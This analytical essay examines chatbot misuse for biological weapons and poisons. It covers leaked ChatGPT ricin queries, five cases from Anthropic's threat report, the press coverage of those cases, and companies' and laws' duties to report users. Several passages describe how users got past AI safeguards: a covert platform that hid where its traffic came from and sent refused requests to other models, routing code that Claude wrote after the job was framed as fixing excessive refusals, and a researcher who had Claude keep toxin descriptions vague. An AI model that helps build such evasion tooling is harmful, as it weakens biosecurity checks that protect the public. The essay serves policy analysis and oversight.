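A more serious problem is that, as 이 notes, nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing a crime or testing how the chatbot would react. OpenAI suspended them, which shows that they had broken its rules but not that they wanted to hurt anyone. The reports give direct evidence of purpose for only one person, who spoke of killing their parents, and even that person may have been trying to provoke the chatbot. It would be wrong to describe these hundreds of cases as hundreds of attempts to cause harm, though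 it would be odd if none of them were.

Scientists in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* caution that producing a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. A student who understands a written protocol may still contaminate every sample, and reviewers who only read a chatbot's answers can't tell how often that would happen.

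This objection has limits. Ynetnews also mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols, so the models have some practical as well as theoretical knowledge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies large-scale risks from AI, worries that groups that already have staff and money could use a chatbot to analyse a failed experiment and improve the next one. The objection is also much stronger for viruses than for poisons. AI industry leaders have asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, CybersecAsia reports. Screening would make it harder to get from a pathogen's design to its production, but it wouldn't affect a toxin that comes from a bean.

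These objections don't change the finding that there were many requests and that some got through. If there were 300 users and 95% of them were curious or testing the system, 15 would remain, counting only those OpenAI noticed on one company's product in one year. The percentage is invented, but it would have to be very close to 100 for the problem to disappear. The safeguards failed whatever the percentage, because a poisoner who typed the same words as a bored student would have received the same guide from ChatGPT.

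## Scientists whose use of Claude Anthropic reported in September 2026

The people in the Wall Street Journal's story were mostly strangers asking ChatGPT about poisons. The biological section of Anthropic's threat-intelligence report, published on September 10, 2026, instead describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for grant applications, data analysis, protein design and editing.

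Anthropic describes the five cases as uses of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. In each case, someone bypassed the controls that stop people in certain countries from using Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those countries, but Anthropic doesn't say where the scientists worked. It also withholds the names of their institutions and most of the technical detail, partly because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's description of each case.

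| Case | Who the user appeared to be | Model | What the classifier did | How much Claude helped, according to Anthropic | Ground given for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute, on a covert access platform | Unknown | Blocked every exchange about the application | No estimate; Claude later edited research outputs | None specific to the case |
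| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Limited, mainly clerical | None specific to the case |
| Orthopoxvirus grant | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Let the work through | No estimate; Claude drafted the whole application | None specific to the case |
| Venom atlas | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Unknown | Let most of the work through, by design | No estimate | Use from an unsupported region |
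| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national public programme | Unknown | Let most of the work through, by design | No estimate | Use from an unsupported region |

Anthropic found no biological misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so the unknown models were versions of Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic gives an overall estimate of uplift only for the bird flu researcher, and describes what happened after the ban only for the chikungunya platform. For the rest, it says it banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

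### Chikungunya work at a military institute

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. They wanted to study how the virus spreads and evades the immune system, and planned to look for changes that made it more harmful to animals.

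Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. It was worried because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It also notes that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. That concern is fair, but natural outbreaks are also the best legitimate reason to study a virus.

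Although the classifier had blocked the application, Anthropic's investigators kept looking and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Many were virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't keep customers' conversations. Its developers described academic researchers as customers annoyed by Claude's refusals, and set it up to send the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic hasn't said which model that was or whether it answered. The applicants may well have got help elsewhere.

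Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and within weeks had resumed developing the platform, which now sent biology requests to more permissive models before Claude could refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. A biological classifier has no obvious reason to react to routing software.

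Claude also helped edit the scientists' chikungunya research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mostly as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic infers that this project, too, had advanced beyond a funding proposal. It doesn't say what the outputs were, so we can't tell how far the project had advanced.

Some press coverage missed the later editing. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes an NBC News report that Anthropic blocked all of the researchers' attempts. That is true of the grant application but not of the editing. According to a subheading in the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic shut down the work. Anthropic can shut down an account, but it cannot stop work in the laboratory.

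The case also only partly supports Anthropic's conclusion that its classifiers robustly guard the subjects they were designed for. The classifier caught an application that openly proposed to enhance a virus, but apparently didn't catch the write-up of the same line of research, which described the work in milder terms.

### Bird flu on the weaker models

Also in May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to study how highly pathogenic avian influenza, or bird flu, adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. This kind of bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Almost nobody has immunity to it, so a version that did spread efficiently could cause a severe pandemic.

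The researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. Claude helped plan and design studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and edit the results. According to Anthropic, the plan involved genetic changes associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread in animals. It was at a very early stage. The labels on the researcher's genetic data suggested the group probably had the viruses in its laboratory.

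Possessing the material is an alarming step for a would-be poisoner. It means much less for these scientists, because an influenza laboratory normally has influenza viruses. The ladder of seriousness therefore works badly for professionals, who may have dangerous samples without being anywhere near an attack.

Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, and describes it as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". A limited uplift is believable, since Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't do expert-level biology. But "clerical" is an odd word, because coming up with studies and designing them is the intellectual part of research, even if the model's suggestions are mediocre. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and it doesn't report a comparison with what the researcher would have managed alone, so the estimate is the company's reading of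 the transcripts.

Anthropic credits its classifiers with confining the researcher to the weaker models, where it applies fewer safeguards. This is plausible, because the classifiers on its stronger models block work on enhancing potential pandemic pathogens. But the case study doesn't describe the researcher trying a stronger model and getting blocked. Somebody who sends thousands of messages might also choose a small model because it is cheap or already set up. The researcher switched to Haiku after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, which fits either explanation.

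Anthropic also describes the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop the skills and materials for making pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The details it gives don't fully support this. An early plan and some file labels make it likely that a group with the viruses intends to do the experiments, but they don't show that the group has started.

### A poxvirus grant in about an hour

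One Claude user drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox and mpox viruses. The research would take place at a state-associated infectious-disease laboratory with high-containment facilities and live viruses. The application proposed to identify viral genes that disable part of the host's immune response, and to confirm that removing such a gene makes the virus less harmful to mice.

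The experiment would therefore produce a weaker virus. Anthropic argues that the knowledge would be equally useful to someone trying to preserve or strengthen the same function, or to transfer it to another virus. The knowledge does have both uses, but it is reassuring that the laboratory proposed to weaken the virus. The classifier allowed the work because it explicitly focused on doing so.

The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of these customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft the entire grant proposal in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistics and contingency plans.

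Drafting a full grant application usually takes a scientist much longer than an hour, so Claude clearly saved some time. It's hard to tell how much that mattered, because Anthropic doesn't say how good the draft was, how much the customer had worked out beforehand, or whether anyone submitted it. A scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory can presumably write a grant application without help, so Claude may have saved a few weeks of writing in a project that would take years. If the hypothesis was new and good, Claude contributed something more important than time, but only a specialist who read the draft could judge that.

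A weak model helped the bird flu researcher for weeks, and a strong one helped the poxvirus applicant for an hour. Anthropic's safeguards worked roughly as intended in both cases, because the more capable model went to the project that seemed less dangerous. The safeguards depend on the classifier judging the danger correctly from the applicant's own description.

### Venoms and toxins

In the remaining cases, scientists worked on substances that can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides (small protein fragments) from several groups of venomous animals, then developed a computational pipeline to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. Gounder mentions a successful precedent, the GLP-1 drugs, which scientists derived from Gila monster venom.

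Anthropic gives several reasons for concern. The atlas covered molecules that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain. Some of these molecules derive from toxins on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. International assessments of the researcher's location had raised concerns about this class of toxins and about using AI to make weapons from it. The project was also part of a state-supported research programme.

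Anthropic adds that the researchers knew their work was dual-use, because they cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design. The citations could mean that the researchers understood the military value of what they were making, or equally that they were conscientious, since biosecurity experts want protein designers to read and cite such articles. The assessments of the location are better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't identify them, so nobody else can evaluate them.

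The other researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins by computer, again mostly with therapeutic aims and as part of a national research programme. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The World Health Organization lists that fever among the diseases with the greatest potential to cause epidemics. Neither is a weapon by itself, and vaccine developers also work with parts of toxins and single viral proteins.

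The suspicious part of this case is that the researcher, who used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague. The reports were meant for other readers, so the vagueness can't have been only to fool Anthropic's classifier. The programme may have been secret, or the researcher may have wanted to keep unpublished work from rivals, which is common enough in science. Anthropic says the researcher inadvertently disclosed secrets of defensive value, which suggests that it favours the first explanation, but it doesn't publish the secrets.

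The classifier was designed to allow most of the work in both cases, since these were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. A pharmacologist in a supported country could have done the same research without breaking that rule.

### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of what scientists at state institutions usually do with Claude. The company's sweep of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial is slightly better evidence. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days, of which most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential.

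If "most" means more than half, at least 18 of the 35 were ordinary, which leaves at most 17 with dual-use potential. That number could be as low as two or three. Gounder notes that Anthropic neither identifies the projects nor says how many were in each group. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of the five published cases were among the 35.

The sweep doesn't show that 35 suspicious projects appear each month. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story by McPhillips, comes close to suggesting this by describing all 35 or so as research efforts with potentially concerning activity. Even the number with dual-use potential wouldn't be a monthly rate, because research projects last for years and the next sweep would find many of the same ones. The sweep also covers only activity that Anthropic could connect to an institution, so it would miss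 a scientist who had hidden their employer well.

By Anthropic's own account, most of the projects the sweep found with a link to one of these institutions were ordinary, so such a link is weak evidence of anything sinister.

### How the press reported the cases

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern run significant dual-use research, routinely evade its access controls, and often know that the work is dual-use. It says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is aiding, and it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody in the cases had announced a wish to kill everybody, "in a comic book kind of way".

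Many headlines omitted this caution. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents weapons work as a fact, although the article explains that vaccine research can look much the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also describes the scientists' work as weapons development. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, is much stronger than the page's summary, which mentions only potentially dangerous research.

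TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) adds the word "state-sponsored". Governments did support some of this work, but they fund a lot of biology everywhere, and a public grant is different from an order to make a weapon. Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, continues with "Iran-linked cases". Those cases come from other parts of Anthropic's report, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the biologists were Iranian.

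Other journalists were more careful. The Associated Press story on the site of WDBO, a Florida radio station, describes research that could have led to biological weapons. Volz makes clear that Anthropic couldn't determine the purpose of the work, but also calls the cases "potential plots". A plot is a plan to do harm, so even "potential plots" suggests more than the company had found.

Anthropic deserves some of the blame. It put the cases under the heading of biological misuse, in a report otherwise about criminals and spies, and its summaries make the cases sound more alarming than its detailed accounts do. For example, the summary of the poxvirus case mentions an "immune-evasion grant application" but leaves out that the plan was to weaken the virus. Gounder, whose article is otherwise one of the most careful, writes that the applicant wanted to alter orthopoxviruses so that they could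 better evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of the proposed experiment.

### Whether these were attempts

An attempt requires a user who wants to cause harm. Two former officials who read Anthropic's report before its release, both quoted by Volz, came close to saying that there were such users. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, and added that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

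If Weber is right about those programmes, some scientists in those countries work on weapons and would surely want to use the best models. That is a better argument for keeping the models from them than for any conclusion about five particular users, because most biologists in a country with a weapons programme don't work for it.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagrees with the alarmed reading. He told Gounder that biological research is "multi-use", with civilian, defensive and offensive purposes. The pathogens in the cases are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military institutes also have defensive reasons to study infections. The American armed forces do so to protect their troops. Gounder reports that a new biodefence agreement could give the Pentagon up to $2 billion of the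 National Institutes of Health's money.

Klein replies that gain-of-function research at a military institution is concerning even though Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. The military link makes a weapons purpose more likely than it would be at a university, but this doesn't really contradict Koblentz, who can accept it and still insist that such a purpose is far from established. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, who funded the work, and whether there was other evidence of an active programme. Anthropic has published almost none of this. Its investigators may know more, and the governments it informed probably do.

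Much of the disagreement is about secrecy. Koblentz grants that hiding one's work can indicate a weapons programme, but says it can also mean that scientists want the most powerful tools for their research and careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity made the same point to Gounder about the blocks on certain countries, saying that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already have.

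This objection is very strong for false locations and weaker for vague descriptions in a progress report. Every scientist in a blocked country has to conceal their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. Suppose that one in a hundred such projects serves a weapons programme. Learning that the user hid their location leaves the chance at one in a hundred, because all hundred did so. But nobody needs vague descriptions to get access to Claude. If scientists in weapons programmes were five times as likely as others to ask for them, such a request would raise the chance to just under 5%. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning the toxin researcher's instruction deserves more attention than all the false locations together, though it still falls well short of proof.

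The scientists also chose to use milder language in the chikungunya outputs, though they didn't need to do so just to get access. The language may have been a disguise, but it may also have been accurate, since biologists often learn what a gene does by disrupting it. Or the scientists may have known that journals and funders dislike the phrase "gain of function". Anthropic could clear this up by letting independent virologists confidentially compare the text with the experiments.

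Anthropic argues that a scientist's evident sincerity doesn't rule out that their work serves a weapons programme. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic's source is Ken Alibek, the programme's First Deputy Director, who defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the offensive purpose of their work only after they were promoted to an inner circle. If a chatbot company had seen those scientists' conversations before their promotion, it would have found papers, data and honest talk of vaccines.

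The comparison with Biopreparat is a good reason not to treat innocent-looking logs as proof of innocence, but it isn't evidence of guilt. If applied carelessly, it would make every state laboratory a suspect and leave the scientists no way to clear themselves. The Biopreparat case also shows that the decisive evidence is likely to come from an insider like Alibek, who knew what the institution was for.

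A scientist who sincerely believes they are working on a vaccine doesn't intend harm and so hasn't attempted it, even if their director plans to use the results in a weapon. The attempt would be the director's, and the director may never have used Claude. Anyone who counts attempts from chat logs would miss it.

Another criticism is that Anthropic's suspicion has no clear limit. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 essay by Cremieux, argues that technological development is inherently dual-use, and that requiring Fable's original safeguards on every model would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The essay was responding to the launch of Fable 5, not to these cases, but its objection has some force in the venom case. If a project is suspect because its results could in principle hurt someone, so is most of pharmacology. The objection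 applies much less to bird flu, where the planned experiments themselves could create something dangerous.

On the published evidence, none of the five cases qualifies as an attempt. The chikungunya project comes closest, because it combined a military institute, a plan to make a virus more harmful, and a later change in how the authors described it. The poxvirus application is the furthest from an attempt. Calling all five attempts would obscure how they differ from a case in which someone asks for ricin and says whom they want to kill, because that person has stated an intent to harm and these scientists have not.

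Anthropic was entitled to ban the accounts without settling these questions. The users had broken its rules on location, and Volz reports that it chose to err on the side of caution because missing a real weapons project could do so much harm. A ban inconveniences a legitimate scientist, while an undetected weapon could kill many people, so a fairly small probability that a scientist is building a weapon is enough to justify a ban, but not enough to justify telling the public that the scientist was building one.

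The danger does not depend entirely on intent. Anthropic notes that the bird flu research creates opportunities for laboratory accidents and produces knowledge that others could misuse. An accident with a virus adapted to mammals would be just as bad if the scientist had wanted only to predict the next pandemic. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but noted that its efforts were voluntary. Gounder quotes him as saying that no American policy requires developers to evaluate frontier models for biological risks on the scale of national security.

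## When companies tell the authorities

After banning a user, a company can do nothing further, warn other developers, or refer the user to the police or another authority. According to OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

Banning a user is easy and keeps the conversations private, but the user still has whatever they learned and can sign up with a competitor. Warning other developers makes it harder to switch, and the warning may not need to name anyone, since a description of a network of accounts can be enough. Only the authorities can search a house for castor beans, but they need to know who the user is, so a mistaken referral can hurt an innocent person much more than a mistaken ban.

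### The written policies

OpenAI's published policy is to tell the police when a user's conversations point to an "imminent and credible" danger to somebody else. Software flags an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a deeper investigation. There, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from experts in mental health and behaviour. The user doesn't have to mention a target, a means and a time, because people planning violence may not tell ChatGPT all three.

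Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. The complaint is fair because the statement leaves out the structured criteria, and "credible" could mean a one-in-two or a one-in-fifty chance of violence.

Anthropic is less explicit. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that Anthropic's privacy policy of September 10, 2026, allows it to share data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property. An earlier wording, which ConductAtlas recorded in May, allowed Anthropic to disclose data if it determined that this was necessary to protect somebody's health and safety. The new wording requires slightly less certainty but more serious harm. Both versions allow Anthropic to disclose data without committing it to do so.

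On its page about investigations, Anthropic says only that it shares what it has learned with governments "when relevant". Its September threat-intelligence report comes closer to a rule for biology. Anthropic writes there that in a simple world, where malicious users always made their intent obvious, it would report them to the relevant authorities.

Google's company-wide disclosure rules, which predate its Gemini chatbot, let it give information to a government agency when it reasonably believes that this can prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats, school shootings and kidnappings, which are all far more urgent than most cases of suspected biological misuse.

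The companies have separate rules for government requests for user data. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) makes a similar exception for danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Government requests help once the police have a suspect, whereas a referral from a company can alert them to someone they didn't know about.

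### The account OpenAI didn't refer

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described several scenarios involving gun violence. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some employees thought the conversations showed real intent and several urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but decided the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by AI CERTs' count.

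Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not referred the account because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since consulted experts and made its criteria more flexible, and that it would refer the same account if it were discovered now.

O'Leary dates the work with the experts to several months before the letter, so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. If it had then reviewed its old bans, it might have found this account in time. The letter mentions no such review. This is easy to say in hindsight, but rechecking the most serious old cases whenever a company loosens its criteria seems a low-effort precaution.

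After the ban, the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed this account, and the company discovered it after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

One terrible case can't show where the threshold should be, because that also depends on how many similar users OpenAI banned who never hurt anyone. If there were 999 of them, then under the old threshold OpenAI failed to report one killer and spared 999 other people a visit from the police. Many people would accept those visits to save eight lives, but they would also want to know how likely the police were to prevent the attack.

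OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country or type of threat, so it isn't clear whether referrals have risen or whether any concerned a toxin. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It is also adding a milder measure than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

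OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. One of its two examples is a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the authorities released the man on August 13 after 54 days, so they must have detained him around June 20. That was before the third quarter began, so the case probably isn't one of the 200, but it shows that a referral can lead to an arrest. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had steered the conversation.

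### Two threats that Anthropic reported

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to Constantin, who draws on the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring detected the messages and a human review team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her, and by September 30 she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she used AI like a "diary".

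In August, Anthropic reported a man who claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. Anthropic made this referral before the new privacy policy, so it was already reporting users before the wording changed.

In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) accepts that Anthropic had good reason to speak up in both cases, but objects that outsiders can't see who decides, how fast, or what threshold they apply. Speed is a real concern. The man in San Francisco wrote his message on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, which is a long delay if he meant it.

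Both of these users named a target and claimed to have a gun. The Florida charge is based on a law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, so the message itself could be the crime. Asking how to make ricin is usually not a crime, so police who receive a referral about biology may have to find evidence of a plan or materials before they can do much.

### The same choice in biology

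OpenAI reportedly banned the accounts behind the hundreds of queries about biological weapons and poisons without telling any authorities. In its chikungunya case, Anthropic told governments and the affected AI developers about the covert platform.

This looks the wrong way round given the evidence of intent. Anthropic doesn't claim that its scientists meant any harm, whereas one ChatGPT user asked for ricin and spoke of killing their parents. Either OpenAI thought the danger wasn't credible or nobody considered a referral. The user made the request in early 2026, when the more flexible criteria were probably already in use. The user may have been joking, and that might be obvious from the log. But if the published accounts are right, the user had named the victims and the means, which is more than OpenAI's policy strictly requires for a referral.

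Part of the contrast comes from who receives the information. Anthropic passed on intelligence about a network in countries where it doesn't offer its service. A government can learn from that without arresting anyone, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it identified the scientists. Referring the ricin user would have meant identifying a particular person to the police, which would likely have led to a search or an arrest. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for that.

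Warning other developers made sense in the chikungunya case, since a competitor's model was receiving the requests that Claude refused, but it didn't stop the operator for long. The industry has a regular channel for such warnings in the Frontier Model Forum, which large American developers founded, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists it as a partner. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the agreement doesn't show how often they do so or whether OpenAI warned anyone about the users it banned. If companies shared the identities of individuals, a biologist wrongly banned by one could lose access to every major chatbot, and an appeal to the first company might not undo the other bans.

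Requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it suits guns much better than pathogens. Someone with a rifle can attack the same day, but making a biological weapon would take weeks or months, according to the specialists OpenAI consulted. For most of that time, no attack is imminent. A company that waits until one is may refer the case only after the user has stopped asking questions and gone into a laboratory. For biology, it would be better to put more weight on how many people could die and less on how soon. OpenAI's flexible criteria allow some of this, but its policy still uses the word "imminent".

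### Legal duties

CybersecAsia notes that no US federal statute requires an AI company to report a user's questions about making weapons. Federal privacy law does allow communications providers to voluntarily disclose information in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and the companies' own policies use similar language. Newer AI laws require developers to report certain incidents.

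| Law | Status | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after a model is stolen or escapes control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same kinds of incident | 72 hours |
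| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applicable since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats | Seven days, or 48 hours to congressional leaders in the most serious cases |

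None of the three enacted laws requires a company to report a user just for making an attempt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a company must report an incident in this category only if the harm has already happened. Someone who used a chatbot to poison both parents would fall far below that threshold. The European threshold is lower, since a single death caused directly or indirectly by an AI system can count as a serious incident. But if the model refuses and the user gives up, there is no such incident to report.

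The federal bill might go further, because a chatbot that gave a stranger a working guide to a poison could conceivably count as having a dangerous capability. Even then, the company would be reporting a failure of its model, and the authorities might never learn the user's name.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to requiring companies to report a user. A hosting service that suspects somebody has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime threatening a person's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The ricin request could well meet that description. However, the rule applies to services that store information for their users, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as one.

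On June 10, 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge, the Government of Canada introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations. They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The bill's seven categories of harmful content include incitement to violence and terrorism but not instructions for weapons, so it is unclear how far these requirements would cover biology.

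Courts could also create a duty to report. Futurism mentions a series of lawsuits against OpenAI for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot company that has read such a threat has the same duty. The company could reply that a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge whether the threat is real.

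### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Supporters of a duty to report can argue that it would provide early warning. Anthropic argues that AI companies see signs of threats that even governments can't, and that these signs give officials time to respond through policy or, in extreme cases, the police. That time is especially valuable when the threat is a pathogen, because an outbreak may be well under way before anyone recognises it as an attack.

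A legal duty to report would also make the decision easier to scrutinise. A company now decides in private whether to report a conversation that may embarrass it, particularly if its own chatbot supplied the instructions. OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user could only try to persuade their superiors, but with such a duty they could have cited the law.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that companies should have to report clear threats. It concedes that this might not have resolved the Tumbler Ridge case, where the threat was less clear, and proposes an independent body of experts to decide borderline cases. Such a body would be particularly useful for biology, because a reviewer who can recognise a threat to shoot someone may not know whether a question about a toxin is routine pharmacology.

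American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, which shows that a large company can run a compulsory reporting system. But this material is easier to identify than a biological threat, because it is illegal whatever the user's reason for having it, and software can match it against known images. A question about ricin may be a threat or homework, and companies can't tell which by checking it against a database.

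A reporting duty with heavy penalties could therefore produce many false accusations. If the company in the earlier hypothetical example reported everything its two-stage detector flagged, the police would investigate about 12 innocent people for every plotter. Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent people, but a company that faced fines only for reporting too little would have a reason to report them anyway. An Epoch Times article makes this objection to Canada's Bill C-34, under which penalties could reach 3% of a company's global revenue. The article predicts that companies will monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police.

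A wrongly accused biologist could have their laboratory searched, lose a grant or have trouble with a visa. In some countries the consequences could be much worse, which is partly why Anthropic withheld its scientists' names. People who use a chatbot as a diary also have a privacy interest in what they write, even when it is ugly. Some might stop writing about violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

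Users might also move to models that nobody monitors. The chikungunya platform shows that determined people do switch, although its users did so because Claude refused their requests, not because they feared the police. This objection is strongest for people who already hide their identity. It is weaker for someone who types a threat into an ordinary account, as the Florida woman allegedly did even though Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to tell the police.

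On balance, a narrow duty to report looks better than a broad one or none. It could cover users who say they intend to hurt someone and ask for help with a biological agent or toxin. A person would review each case before any report, and companies would not be penalized for honest mistakes about whether to report. This duty would miss people who conceal their purpose, and it would have left the Tumbler Ridge decision to OpenAI because no biological agent was involved. It would not have required Anthropic to report any of its five scientific cases, but it would probably have required OpenAI to tell the police about the user who asked for ricin.

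## Criminal cases involving toxins and chatbots

Everything publicly known about the ChatGPT user who asked for ricin and spoke of killing their parents comes from leaks. A criminal case usually offers more, including a suspect, seized objects, and some account of the suspect's other sources of information. The most serious case so far to involve both a chatbot and a toxin is in India, where police accuse a doctor of trying to make ricin for Islamic State.

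### The arrests in Gujarat

On November 7, 2025, officers from the Anti-Terrorism Squad (ATS) of the western Indian state of Gujarat stopped a car near a toll plaza outside Ahmedabad. *The Bioterror Conspiracy* (Shah, 2025) reports that they had a tip-off and expected a gunrunning case. The car contained three pistols, 30 cartridges and about four litres of castor oil. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*, the oil prompted questions that led police to ricin.

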